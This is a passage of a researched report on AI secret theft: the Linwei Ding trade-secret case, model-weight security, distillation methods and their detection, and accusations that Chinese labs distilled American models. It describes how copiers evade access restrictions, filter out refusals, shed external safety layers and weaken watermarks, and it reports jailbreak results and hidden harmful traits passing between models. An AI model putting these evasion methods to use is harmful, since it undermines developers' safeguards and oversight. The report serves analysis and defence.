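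Ding had ties to two Chinese companies that he did not disclose to Google. In June 2022 the head of Rongshu, a startup that planned to develop software for AI chips, offered him the job of chief technology officer at about $14,800 a month. Ding spent five months in China that winter and helped Rongshu raise money. By May 2023 he had founded his own company, Zhisuan, to build software for managing AI supercomputers. A document he circulated there said that he and his colleagues had experience with Google's system and "just need to replicate and upgrade it".

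Google found out in stages:

1. On 2 December 2023 Ding uploaded more files while he was in China, and Google detected it.
2. On 8 December he told a Google investigator that he had wanted a record of his own work. He signed a statement that he had deleted all copies, but did not mention the earlier uploads.
3. On 14 December he booked a one-way flight to Beijing for 7 January, and on 26 December he resigned.
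4. On 29 December Google learned that he had presented Zhisuan to investors in Beijing. It locked his laptop, searched his network history and discovered the earlier uploads. Security cameras showed a colleague scanning Ding's badge at the office on days when he was in China.
5. On 6 January 2024, the day before his flight, the FBI searched his home.

More than 19 months had passed since the first upload. Google had guards, activity logs and software for spotting suspicious data transfers, but an employee still got the documents out with a notes application. This is probably the most worrying fact in the case for anyone who hopes American laboratories can keep a long lead by guarding their secrets.

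### The trial and the verdict

Most of the evidence that Ding wanted to help the Chinese state came from late 2023. He cited China's national AI policies in a presentation for investors. In his application to a government-sponsored talent programme in Shanghai, he wrote that his product would help China build computing infrastructure "on par with the international level". A Zhisuan memo proposed selling services to government agencies and universities. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* adds that he intended to help two state-controlled bodies with a supercomputer and custom AI chips.

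Ding's lawyers argued that the documents were not trade secrets because Google had protected them badly. They said that more than 160,000 employees and contractors could open many of them, and that Google labelled its confidential files incoherently. But the indictment claims that Google gave access to the trade secrets only to employees who needed them for their work. The lawyers also said that Ding had never used, transferred or tried to sell the documents.

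On 29 January 2026, after three hours of deliberation, the jury found him guilty on all 14 counts, seven of theft and seven of economic espionage.

### Why the espionage convictions did not stand

In June 2025, well before the trial, Chhabria allowed the espionage charges to go ahead but called the claim that Ding wanted to benefit China rather than himself "dubious", according to Law360's *USA v. Ding* (2024). On 20 August 2026 he threw out all seven espionage convictions and let the seven theft convictions stand, as Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports.

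Prosecutors had charged Ding with thefts between May 2022 and April 2023, but his dealings with state bodies began in September 2023. Judge Chhabria did not think a reasonable jury could infer what Ding intended in April from what he did that autumn. Prosecutors replied that he might have planned to work with state bodies from the start, and that he had downloaded the documents to his own computer in December 2023, after those dealings began. The judge answered that they had never told the jury this download was a theft.

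The espionage charges required prosecutors to prove that Ding intended or knew the theft would benefit the Chinese state. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* concludes that they "never proved he was working for China", which the law did not require. Judge Chhabria did not rule out that Ding wanted to help the Chinese government at some point. The case might have ended differently if prosecutors had charged the December download as a separate theft.

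On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay about $189,000 in restitution. Sources differ on the fine, which was $2,500 according to Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, and $25,000 according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. The defence had asked for three months of home confinement. Prosecutors had asked for 70 months in prison, according to the Vietnamese news site Soha's *Ăn trộm 14.000 trang tài liệu mật AI mang về Trung Quốc*.

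Chhabria thought the standard sentencing range of zero to six months was too low for a "systematic, brazen effort to steal Google's property". American sentencing guidelines base the range for theft largely on the financial loss, so the low range suggests that the court did not attribute a large loss to Ding.

The Justice Department is appealing the dismissal of the espionage charges, according to Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026), and Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. January headlines that call him guilty of economic espionage are out of date because of the dismissal, but an appeals court could reinstate that verdict.

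On 19 October the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, the start-up programme MiraclePlus and three linked companies, saying that MiraclePlus had given Zhisuan seed capital. MiraclePlus denies investing, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case* (2026). The indictment describes an agreement in which Ding gave an affiliate 7 percent of Zhisuan in return for capital, but a signed agreement does not prove that anyone paid. China's commerce ministry said the country's AI achievements had "nothing to do with" stolen secrets. Sanctions are weaker evidence than a verdict because the government can impose them without proving its case to a jury.

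Little in the public record suggests that China gained much from the theft. Ding's lawyers say that Zhisuan is defunct. Even a working company would have needed years and many chips to build a supercomputer from Google's documents, much as the Soviet Union still needed reactors after it had the plans for a bomb.

### Chips and memory

Chip-makers have lost secrets to competitors that already had factories and could use what they received. Several of the best-documented cases have reached the courts, and China was not always the country that stood to gain:

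| Technology | Who gained or stood to gain | What prosecutors or courts did |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC's manufacturing methods (Taiwan) | SMIC, China | A Californian jury found against SMIC in a civil case in 2009, and SMIC settled for $200 million and shares |
| Micron's memory designs (United States) | UMC, Taiwan, and its partner Fujian Jinhua, China | UMC pleaded guilty to a trade-secret offence in 2020 and paid $60 million; a judge acquitted Jinhua in 2024 |
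| Samsung's memory manufacturing (South Korea) | CXMT, China | A court sentenced a former manager to seven years in February 2025; prosecutors charged ten more people that December |
| SK Hynix's chip technology (South Korea) | Huawei, China | A court sentenced a former employee to 18 months in November 2024 |
| TSMC's 2-nanometre process (Taiwan) | Tokyo Electron, Japan | Prosecutors charged three people in August 2025 and the company's Taiwanese subsidiary that December |
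| Technology from ASML and NXP (Netherlands) | Russia | A Dutch court sentenced a former engineer to three years in July 2025 |

Trial courts set the prison terms in the table, and appeals can change them. The December 2025 charges in the Samsung case remain allegations unless a court confirms them. South Korean prosecutors said one engineer copied hundreds of manufacturing steps by hand, and that the stolen process helped CXMT mass-produce advanced memory. If they are right, this theft helped China more than Ding's did, because CXMT had a factory where it could use the process.

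Proving that a theft was meant to help a foreign state has been hard outside AI too. Jinhua had state backing, but the judge found the evidence against it insufficient. In July 2026 the Justice Department dropped a 15-year-old economic espionage case against Pangang, a Chinese state-owned company, and cannot bring the charges again, according to the law firm Sidley's *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case* (2026).

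Prosecutors have succeeded when they could show direct contact with the Chinese government. In 2021 an American jury convicted Xu Yanjun, an officer of China's Ministry of State Security, of plotting to steal aircraft-engine technology. The case did not involve AI, but it is firm evidence that Chinese intelligence has tried to steal industrial secrets.

American companies also accuse one another. Elon Musk's xAI sued OpenAI in September 2025, alleging that OpenAI had hired xAI engineers to get xAI's secrets, which OpenAI denied. In 2020 the court that later tried Ding sentenced Anthony Levandowski to 18 months in prison for taking a file on self-driving cars from Google before he went to Uber. His sentence was longer than Ding's, though no foreign country stood to benefit. Trump pardoned him in 2021. Secrets taken in this way can narrow the gap between two American companies without changing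 the American lead over China. These cases also suggest that engineers have ordinary career reasons to take documents with them, whichever country they move to.

The Straits Times reported that in November 2026 Nvidia's board was investigating a matter involving its chief executive, Jensen Huang, and a businesswoman whom US security services suspect of being a Chinese intelligence asset, which China denies. While the review was still open, Nvidia said the board had no reason to believe anyone had compromised company secrets or national security.

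### The security of model weights

Neither these cases nor well-known security failures at AI companies show that a state has stolen the weights of a frontier model. In 2023 someone leaked the weights of Meta's first Llama model after the company had shared them with approved researchers. The same year a hacker got into an internal discussion forum at OpenAI, but not into the systems that held its models. OpenAI believed the hacker was a private individual. Aschenbrenner, who worked there at the time, warned the board afterwards that the company was doing too little to keep out foreign spies.

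A successful theft might also stay secret. The thief would have no reason to announce it, and the company might not notice, since copying the weights leaves the originals in place.

In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Nevo, Lahav and colleagues at RAND describe 38 ways to steal weights, from bribing an employee to breaking into the building. They define five security levels by the strongest attacker that a system could probably stop:

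| Security level | Attacker | Typical resources |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateur | One person, a few days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional acting alone | One person, a few weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal gang or malicious insider | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Leading intelligence service, routine operation | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | Leading intelligence service, top priority | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

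A government that believed AGI would decide who dominated the world would presumably make stealing the weights a top priority. Only security level 5 would be enough to stop it, and RAND researchers concluded in 2024 that no company could reach that level without help from national security agencies.

Companies have set lower targets for themselves. When Anthropic adopted stronger protections in May 2025, it aimed to stop criminals, corporate spies and most insiders, but not a state that singled the company out for a sophisticated attack. Google DeepMind's 2025 safety framework uses RAND's scale and recommends level 2 for models that could give serious help with a cyberattack and level 4 for models that could fully automate AI research. Meeting these targets on paper does not show that a defence would survive a determined attack.

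The large size of model weights makes them easier to protect. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte. A thief could send that out in about 22 hours at 100 megabits per second, but would need about three months at 1 megabit per second. Limiting outgoing traffic therefore gives a company time to notice a theft. Such a limit would have done little to stop Ding, whose 14,000 pages were tiny by comparison, so a laboratory could protect its weights and still lose the ideas it needs to stay ahead.

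### China's accusations against the United States

China says it is a victim of the same kind of theft. In December 2024 its national cybersecurity emergency centre accused an American intelligence agency of breaking into a materials research institute and a large technology company to steal commercial secrets. In October 2025 the Ministry of State Security accused the US National Security Agency (NSA) of attacking the centre that keeps China's official time. No independent court has tested either claim, so they carry roughly the same weight as an American official's accusation against China.

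Better evidence comes from NSA documents that Edward Snowden, a former contractor, gave to journalists. They showed that the agency had broken into Huawei's servers, as the *New York Times* and *Der Spiegel* reported in 2014. The US government replied that it spies for national security and does not pass foreign companies' secrets to American competitors.

The distinction between spying to assess a rival's progress and stealing its know-how may be hard to maintain in an AI race. An intelligence agency trying to learn how close a Chinese company was to AGI would look for many of the same files as a competitor trying to copy the company's work. Chinese officials who discovered the break-in would have little way of knowing its purpose.

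## What distillation can and cannot copy

Distillation lets a company copy some of a rival model's abilities while using it as an ordinary customer. Researchers call the stronger model the "teacher" and the weaker one the "student". The company gets neither the teacher's weights nor its training data, so the result depends heavily on which questions it asks and how good the student already is.

### How the method works

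An academic project shows how little distillation can require. Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, trained a model to reason through hard problems in four steps:

1. Choose prompts. They gathered 59,029 questions, mostly in mathematics, from 16 sources.
2. Collect answers. They sent each question to Google's Gemini Flash Thinking model and saved both its written reasoning and its answer.
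3. Filter. They removed failed requests, badly formatted questions and any question that either of two existing models could already solve. From the rest they picked 1,000 across 50 subject areas, favouring those with long reasoning.
4. Train. They took Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Alibaba, and trained it to predict the saved text one token at a time.

Training took 26 minutes on 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or about seven chip-hours. Training on all 59,000 examples brought no substantial gain over the filtered set, while training on a random 1,000 did much worse. Much of the filtering did not depend on Gemini's answers, so someone copying a model could do that part first and send the teacher model far fewer requests.

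### Probabilities or text alone

A developer that distils its own model can use more than the text. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, trained the student on the probability that the teacher gave to every possible answer. A neural network gives each answer i a score z_i and turns the scores into probabilities:

q_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

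T, the "temperature", is normally 1, and a higher value spreads the probabilities out. Scores of 10, 5 and 0 become 99.3, 0.7 and 0.005 percent at a temperature of 1, but 67, 24 and 9 percent at 5. The higher temperature makes it much easier to see which wrong answer the teacher scored as nearly right.

Training then adjusts the student to reduce this loss:

L = T² · H(p, q) + λ · H(y, q′)

Here p and q are the teacher's and the student's probabilities at the high temperature, q′ is the student's at a temperature of 1, and y is the correct answer. H is the cross-entropy, H(p, q) = −Σ p_i log q_i, which is smallest when the student's probabilities match the target. The weight λ is small, and the factor T² keeps the first term's influence from shrinking as the temperature rises.

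On a test of handwritten digits, a small network made 146 errors when trained normally and 74 when trained by distillation, while its teacher made 67. Hinton and colleagues then removed every 3 from the student's training examples. After they corrected a single number in the network, the student recognised 98.6 percent of the 3s in the test. It had learned what a 3 looks like from the probabilities the teacher gave for images of other digits.

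An outside customer usually gets much less information than the model's developer has. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) notes that some services return token probabilities or reasoning along with the answer, which helps a copier. With text alone, the copier sees only the token the teacher produced at each step and has to train the student as if every other token were equally wrong. Each example therefore contains less information, so the copier may need more examples.

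### Why reasoning and grades are valuable

Written reasoning makes up for some of this loss. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (Rawat, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that the output of DeepSeek's R1 model on the s1 questions averaged about 5,090 words with the reasoning and 280 without it. The longer text shows how the model breaks up a problem, checks steps and abandons bad approaches, which the student can learn to reproduce.

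The student can benefit even when the teacher is wrong. A grading model marked the final answer correct in only 53.6 percent of the 1,000 examples in *s1*. Muennighoff and colleagues kept the wrong ones to capture the process of reasoning.

That grader was Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A copier can also have a strong model grade the student's answers, instead of writing answers for the student to imitate. DeepSeek did something similar with its own model, as *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes. DeepSeek-V3 compared pairs of answers four times each, and the company used 66,000 of these pairs to train a "reward model" that scores new answers. The student then learns to produce answers that score higher. A company could use a rival's model instead of DeepSeek-V3 to compare the answers.

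A student model trained too long on a model's scores learns to score well without giving better answers, so DeepSeek used such scores only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in its final training stage. Developers can often check answers in mathematics and programming automatically, without a rival's model. A rival model's grades are more useful for writing and advice, where no simple check exists.

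### From copied style to copied skill

Early attempts at distillation copied a model's manner better than its ability. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained several open models on ChatGPT conversations that people had posted online. Human raters judged about 70 percent of the best imitation model's answers to be at least as good as ChatGPT's. The imitation models used lists where ChatGPT did and sounded just as confident.

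On factual questions answerable from Wikipedia, however, the score of an open model with 13 billion parameters fell from 20 to 15 after this training, while ChatGPT scored 31. Training the original model instead on about 6,000 ChatGPT answers to similar questions raised its score from 20 to 27, closing almost two-thirds of the gap. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that copying one narrow skill is feasible, but that matching ChatGPT broadly would take an enormous collection of examples or a better starting model.

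By 2025 the starting models were much better. DeepSeek improved one base model, Qwen2.5-32B, in two ways. It trained one version with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and is rewarded for correct answers. It trained the other on 800,000 examples produced with R1, without reinforcement learning.

| Test (percent correct) | Reinforcement learning | Distillation from R1 | R1 itself |
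|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 47.0 | 72.6 | 79.8 |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 91.6 | 94.3 | 97.3 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 55.0 | 62.1 | 71.5 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 40.2 | 57.2 | 65.9 |

Distillation scored higher on every test, but the comparison leaves out the cost of building R1. The comparison shows how much a follower can save once someone else has built a strong teacher model. The student model also scored below R1 on every test, and *DeepSeek-R1* concludes that going beyond existing abilities may still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

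A lab could also get these abilities without copying them. DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning directly to its own much larger base model, and the model's score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. DeepSeek did not give the model a teacher's reasoning to imitate, although some of the web pages in its earlier training data contained answers from OpenAI's models.

The *s1* model solved 15 of the 30 AIME problems, up from 8 before training. Its Gemini teacher solved 18. *s1* solved 17 when the researchers made it think longer by adding the word "Wait" whenever it was about to stop. *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (2025) later found this kind of link between thinking time and accuracy in models with and without distillation. That criticism doesn't affect the rise from 8 to 15, which came before any extra thinking time, but 30 problems is a small test.

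The results from 2023 and 2025 are compatible. Gudibande and colleagues argued that this kind of training mostly draws out knowledge already in the model. Qwen2.5 already had a lot of mathematical knowledge, so it needed to learn how to use that knowledge. If that is right, distillation helps a close follower more than one that is far behind and has only a weak model to train.

Distillation can also fail between models that both seem suitable. Rawat and colleagues trained 24 small student models on about 1,000 examples each, and 19 improved on both of two mathematics tests. The Qwen student that gained the most was trained on reasoning from OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B, and its MATH-500 score rose from 39.8 to 53.4 percent. But one of Meta's Llama models did not improve on both tests in any of four attempts to train it on reasoning from GPT-OSS or Qwen. It did improve when it learned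 from a larger Llama model that wrote no separate reasoning.

### Whether safeguards carry over

A developer that wants to copy mathematical skill collects the model's answers to mathematical questions, which contain almost no refusals. If the developer also collects answers to dangerous questions, it can filter out the refusals.

Some of a teacher model's protection is outside the model. When DeepSeek tested R1 with prompts written to get around its safeguards, 85.9 percent of the answers were unsafe. With a separate risk-control system switched on, the figure fell to 4.3 percent. A student trained on R1's text would not inherit that system. *A Public Theory of Distillation Resistance via Constraint-Coupled Reasoning Architectures* (2026) argues more generally that a student can more easily acquire competence without the controls when safety depends on external layers.

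Experiments on what students inherit have had mixed results:

- The ChatGPT imitators of 2023 became less toxic and learned to decline questionable requests, probably because their training conversations included ChatGPT's refusals.
- *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) compared distilled reasoning models with ordinary chat models. On harmless prompts, stereotyped answers rose from 4.9 to 10.5 percent and toxic ones from 17.7 to 20.3 percent. But in one privacy test, leaks of private information fell from 22.4 to 5.1 percent.
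- *What the Abstention Option Measures* (2026) looked at whether small models decline to answer questions that invite a stereotype. Students that learned from another model's answers kept fewer refusals than students that learned from human answers to the same prompts.

The last comparison is useful because almost any further training can weaken refusals. In that experiment, distillation weakened them more than training on human answers did. But declining to pick a stereotype is very different from refusing to help someone make a weapon, so the result may not apply to the most dangerous requests.

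Developers can pass safety on to a distilled model if they try. In *Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026), the student writes its own answers and the safer teacher provides a training signal for every token. An outside customer normally can't get that signal, but it could still add its own safety training after copying. Whether a distilled model is safe therefore depends largely on what its developer does next, and a company in a hurry might skip the safety training.

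### Hidden traits

Students can also pick up traits that nobody can see in the training text. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues instructed a model to be obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers. They then trained a second model on the numbers alone. As *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) recounts, the second model sometimes came to prefer cats too. Cloud and colleagues called this "subliminal learning". They found that harmful tendencies could pass between models in the same way, and that removing every visible reference to the trait did not prevent it.

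The effect appeared only when teacher and student came from the same base model. Two copies of one base store what they have learned in matching places, so training one to produce the other's outputs also makes the rest of its behaviour more like the other's. If a Chinese developer trained its own base model on an American model's outputs, that model would therefore probably not pick up hidden traits in this way, whether good or bad. The risk is greater when a developer uses one version of a model to train the next.

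Later work disagrees about how general the effect is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes it to LoRA, a training method that adjusts a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (2026) argues that more training data can bring out such traits more strongly.

### What a finished model reveals about its teacher

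The crudest evidence of copying is a model that names the wrong developer when asked who made it. *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (Li, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) reports this in 7 of 27 models. Google's Gemini-Pro, for example, had identified itself in Chinese as a product of the Chinese company Baidu. *Just Ask* (2026) reports the same kind of mistake in 11 of 41 models, including ones from the American institute AllenAI and the French company Mistral.

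Some models identify themselves as other models. Li and colleagues attribute this to hallucination, the tendency of models to produce confident false statements, because the models' outputs differed clearly from those of the models they named. That rules out relabeled copies, but not training on some of a rival's answers. A developer can also train on such answers unintentionally, because text from ChatGPT is common on the web. Gudibande and colleagues collected tens of thousands of examples without contacting OpenAI. *DeepSeek-R1* likewise reports that crawled web pages contained many answers from OpenAI's models, and denies that the company deliberately added such text in the last phase of base training. This is the company's own account, but the same thing could happen to any developer.

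A model's ability to name its own family correctly is weak evidence that it wasn't distilled from another model. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) found that four newer reasoning models named the right family in 314 of about 320 trials. A copier could get the same result by deleting every mention of the teacher's name from the training data.

Similar wording is not much better as evidence. Rawat and colleagues tried to pick out a student's teacher from four candidates by comparing overlapping phrases. This worked every time for one teacher, a third of the time for another and never for the third, when guessing would succeed a quarter of the time. Their own method compares the suspect with an earlier version of itself:

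score = (earlier version's loss on a candidate's text) − (suspect's loss on the same text)

A high score means the suspect model has become unusually good at predicting that candidate's writing. The method identified the right teacher for all 19 students and for seven public models known to be distilled from R1. In one experiment, 32 training examples were enough to leave a detectable trace. But when the researchers hid R1's reasoning and used only its final answers, accuracy fell to zero. The test is therefore weakest for closed models whose reasoning is hidden, including many of the American models that Chinese developers are accused of copying.

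It is harder to decide whether any of the candidates was the teacher at all. On this task, the method detected 13 of the 19 students. When the researchers removed the true teacher from the list, the method wrongly named another model in none of the 19 cases if they had calibrated it on the same teacher, and in 5 of the 19 if they had not. Suppose investigators used it on 100 models, of which 10 had copied a listed company and 90 had copied somebody else. With an error rate of 5 in 19, they would catch about 7 of the 10 and wrongly accuse about 24 of the 90.

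Rawat and colleagues also tried the method on models of unknown origin, and call the findings preliminary. It ranked R1 as the most likely teacher of Alibaba's QwQ-32B, and placed OpenAI's o1 and an earlier QwQ model near the top for R1. But it also ranked R1 and the earlier QwQ model highest for OpenAI's own GPT-OSS. For that test, the earlier version used as a baseline was GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model too different from GPT-OSS to be a good one. The candidates may also have learned from one another, so a high-scoring model may have taught the teacher rather than the model being tested. One of the paper's authors works at OpenAI, which helped fund the research.

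A separate clue is that o1 uses unusual characters more often than most models. On a measure of this, four student models trained on o1's text scored between 0.057 and 0.073, and nine comparison models scored at most 0.037. R1 scored 0.937, more than ten times as high as the known copies of o1, so the measure probably reflects something besides copying, such as the large difference between R1 and the much smaller model that served as its baseline.

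Chen and Du (2026), in *Poster*, trained sample models with and without a teacher model's reasoning and checked which group a suspect model resembled. They detected every distilled model at a threshold that should wrongly flag 2 percent of models that weren't distilled, but they tested only one teacher and one kind of student. Even independently built models can share much of their training text, and *TokenPrint* (2026) concludes more cautiously that outputs cannot reliably establish exactly where a model came from.

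A company can get better evidence of copying by planting a mark in its model's text, usually a slight preference for certain words in certain contexts. In *WoE Wrote It?* (2026), a student trained on 40,000 marked passages picked up the preference. The test wrongly flagged students trained on unmarked text slightly more often than the intended 1 percent of the time. Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, reword the teacher's reasoning before a customer sees it. This makes the text less useful for training and adds a mark that they could detect with "essentially no false alarms".

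A copier that suspects a mark can make it harder to detect. *Watermark Basins* (2026) reports that detection weakens if the copier rewrites the text before training or trains the student further afterwards. Detection also weakens if the investigator asks about subjects outside the copied material. A mark can't settle a dispute over text that the teacher produced before its owner added one. Customers also post marked text online, and a student could pick up the mark from there, so the owner needs records of who sent the requests to show that a particular developer collected the text.

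## Allegations that Chinese developers copied American models

American developers say they have records of this kind for several Chinese companies. Their accusations have become more detailed since January 2025, but most of the evidence is in private company logs or government files, so outsiders can check little of it. Unlike the evidence against Linwei Ding, it has not been tested at trial.

### OpenAI's accusations against DeepSeek

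In early 2025, shortly after DeepSeek's app became the most popular free iPhone app, OpenAI said that it and Microsoft had been banning accounts they suspected of distilling its models. OpenAI had investigated DeepSeek and other companies, according to Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns*. OpenAI did not publish its evidence.

OpenAI went further in a memo to the House Select Committee on China on 12 February 2026, accusing DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American models, TechInformed reports. According to Just Security, OpenAI said DeepSeek employees had developed ways to get around its access restrictions and systematically collect its models' answers. This is more specific than an accusation against suspicious accounts, which could belong to anyone. In written testimony to the same committee, Yusuf Mahmood quotes the memo as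 describing "sophisticated, multi-stage pipelines".

DeepSeek had already denied part of this in 2025, when it told the referees reviewing its R1 paper for *Nature* that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning from OpenAI's models. The denial applies only to R1, not to anything DeepSeek did afterwards.

### Anthropic's February accusation

On 23 February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. An exchange is one request and its answer. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) divides them as follows:

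- MiniMax had over 13 million exchanges, about 79 percent of the total. They concerned programming and the use of software tools.
- Moonshot AI had over 3.4 million, about 21 percent. They covered programming, data analysis, images and agents that operate a computer.
- DeepSeek had over 150,000, about 1 percent. It asked Claude to reason through problems, to grade answers, and to write replies about dissidents and party leaders that would satisfy Chinese censors.

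DeepSeek is the best known of the three, but its share of the exchanges was tiny. The three companies averaged only about 700 exchanges per account, which a programmer with a busy coding agent could reach in a few days. Anthropic therefore relies on patterns as well as volume. It looks for thousands of nearly identical requests from many accounts, all aimed at one ability that would be useful in training.

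Anthropic connects such traffic to a company by comparing internet addresses, payment details, timing and the technical data attached to each request. It says the technical data led to specific researchers at DeepSeek and matched the public profiles of senior staff at Moonshot. In some cases other American companies had seen the same behaviour on their own services.

The case against MiniMax also relies on timing. Anthropic caught the campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training, and found that the traffic matched MiniMax's public product plans. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, nearly half of the traffic moved to it within 24 hours. Ordinary customers also switch to new models quickly, so this shift would be weak evidence on its own.

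Requests are harder to trace to a company when it buys access to a model through a reseller. Anthropic does not sell Claude commercially in China, and resellers there run large networks of accounts. One network had more than 20,000 accounts and mixed requests made to collect training data with those of unrelated customers. An investigator who correctly identified a company as a user of such a network could still misjudge how many of the requests were its own.

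### How much text this was

Anthropic does not say how many tokens Claude wrote in the 16 million exchanges. At an average of 2,000 tokens per exchange, the total would be about 33 billion. That average is a guess, and 500 or 10,000 would also be plausible, giving totals of 8 billion or 165 billion.

These amounts are small compared with the text used to train a base model. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens, according to its technical report. On the 2,000-token assumption, DeepSeek collected 0.3 billion tokens from Claude, or about one for every 50,000 in that training set. Moonshot's 6.8 billion would be about one for every 2,300 of the 15.5 trillion it reported for its Kimi K2 model.

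However, distillation usually takes place after base training, when far fewer examples can matter. *s1* used 1,000 examples, and DeepSeek used 800,000 to distil R1 into smaller models. MiniMax's 13 million exchanges are about 16 times DeepSeek's 800,000 examples. Even DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would be useful, especially as grades, since R1's reward model needed only 66,000 pairs of compared answers.

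An exchange is not always a usable training example, though, because a coding agent may need dozens of exchanges to finish one task, and a careful developer throws away much of its data.

### The White House memo of April

On 23 April, Michael Kratsios, head of the White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy, issued a memo on the copying of American models, about three weeks before Trump was due in Beijing. According to PC Gamer, the memo said the government had information about "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" by foreign entities based mainly in China. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) describes the memo as a warning that copiers obtain American capabilities at a fraction of the cost.

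Kratsios claimed only that copied models "appear" to perform comparably on select benchmarks, according to a paraphrase by ASIS International, a security industry association. A model could do well on a few tests and still be worse at other work. He also warned that people who copy a model can deliberately remove its security protections.

According to TechRadar, the State Department then sent its diplomats a cable telling them to raise the issue with other governments. The cable named DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, the companies that Anthropic had accused in February. The memo and the cable showed that the government took the accusation seriously, but gave the public no new evidence for it.

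### The dispute over Kimi K3

Moonshot introduced Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, on 16 July 2026. In the company's own tests, only Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 did better overall. Six days later Kratsios wrote on X that the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Fable to develop K3. He said Moonshot had built an internal platform for large-scale distillation. Chow (2026) reported the accusation in the South China Morning Post article *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*.

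Kratsios published no evidence (Exame, *Casa Branca acusa chinesa do Kimi K3 de burlar sanções*, 2026). The researchers in Shen's *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (2026) complained mainly about this lack of evidence, and some credited K3's technical innovations instead.

Other sceptics doubted that there was enough time for a large distillation campaign. Anthropic first launched Fable 5 on 9 June, 37 days before K3 appeared, then suspended it and released it again on 1 July. The sceptics counted 15 days from the second release, according to ASCII.jp's *中国AI「Kimi K3」、Fableを蒸留？* (2026), but some collection could have begun after the first. Either period is too short to build a model of this size around Fable's answers, but long enough to add a last round of training on them.

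The public evidence came from K3's own answers. Users shared a screenshot in which it called itself Claude, and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, found that it did so in a significant share of its answers, according to The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*. A repeated error is stronger evidence than one screenshot, but it doesn't show whether the source was Fable or another Anthropic model, or whether Moonshot copied Claude deliberately or found Claude text on the web.

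Anthropic later accused Moonshot of secretly passing some customers' requests to Claude and presenting the replies as Kimi's. If that happened with K3, some of the answers signed "Claude" may have come from Claude itself. Researchers can avoid this problem by testing a downloaded copy, since Moonshot published the full weights later that month.

Kratsios also said that Moonshot had acquired servers with Nvidia's restricted GB300 chips and used them in Thailand, probably to train its models. If he was right, the chips could account for part of K3's quality, and Fable would have contributed less than K3's test scores suggest.

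### Anthropic's September report

Anthropic published a second set of accusations in September, against seven companies. Three of them were DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax again, and the other four were Alibaba, Zhipu (also called Z.ai), Xiaomi and SenseTime. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gives counts for five:

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Claude's text at 2,000 tokens each |
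|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May–July | Over 151 million | 302 billion tokens |
| Moonshot | May–July | Over 23 million | 46 billion |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | 24 billion |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 7 billion |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | 0.8 billion |

The total is more than 11 times the February total, and Alibaba accounts for about 80 percent of it. Alibaba's estimated 302 billion tokens would be a little under 1 percent of the 36 trillion that the company reported for Qwen3, an earlier model. At Anthropic's list price of $25 per million output tokens for its recent Opus models, they would have cost about $7.5 million, excluding any charge for the text Alibaba sent. That is much less than the cost of training a frontier model.

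Some of this traffic was not distillation in the ordinary sense. Anthropic says Alibaba also used Claude to help build its training systems, and that Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up text it had already collected. It accuses DeepSeek and Moonshot of passing on requests from their own customers, with Moonshot forwarding almost 300,000 in one ten-day period. Anthropic says Moonshot saved "at least a portion" of them, so some may have served only to answer a customer. The large numbers are therefore a better measure of unauthorised use of Claude than of training data.

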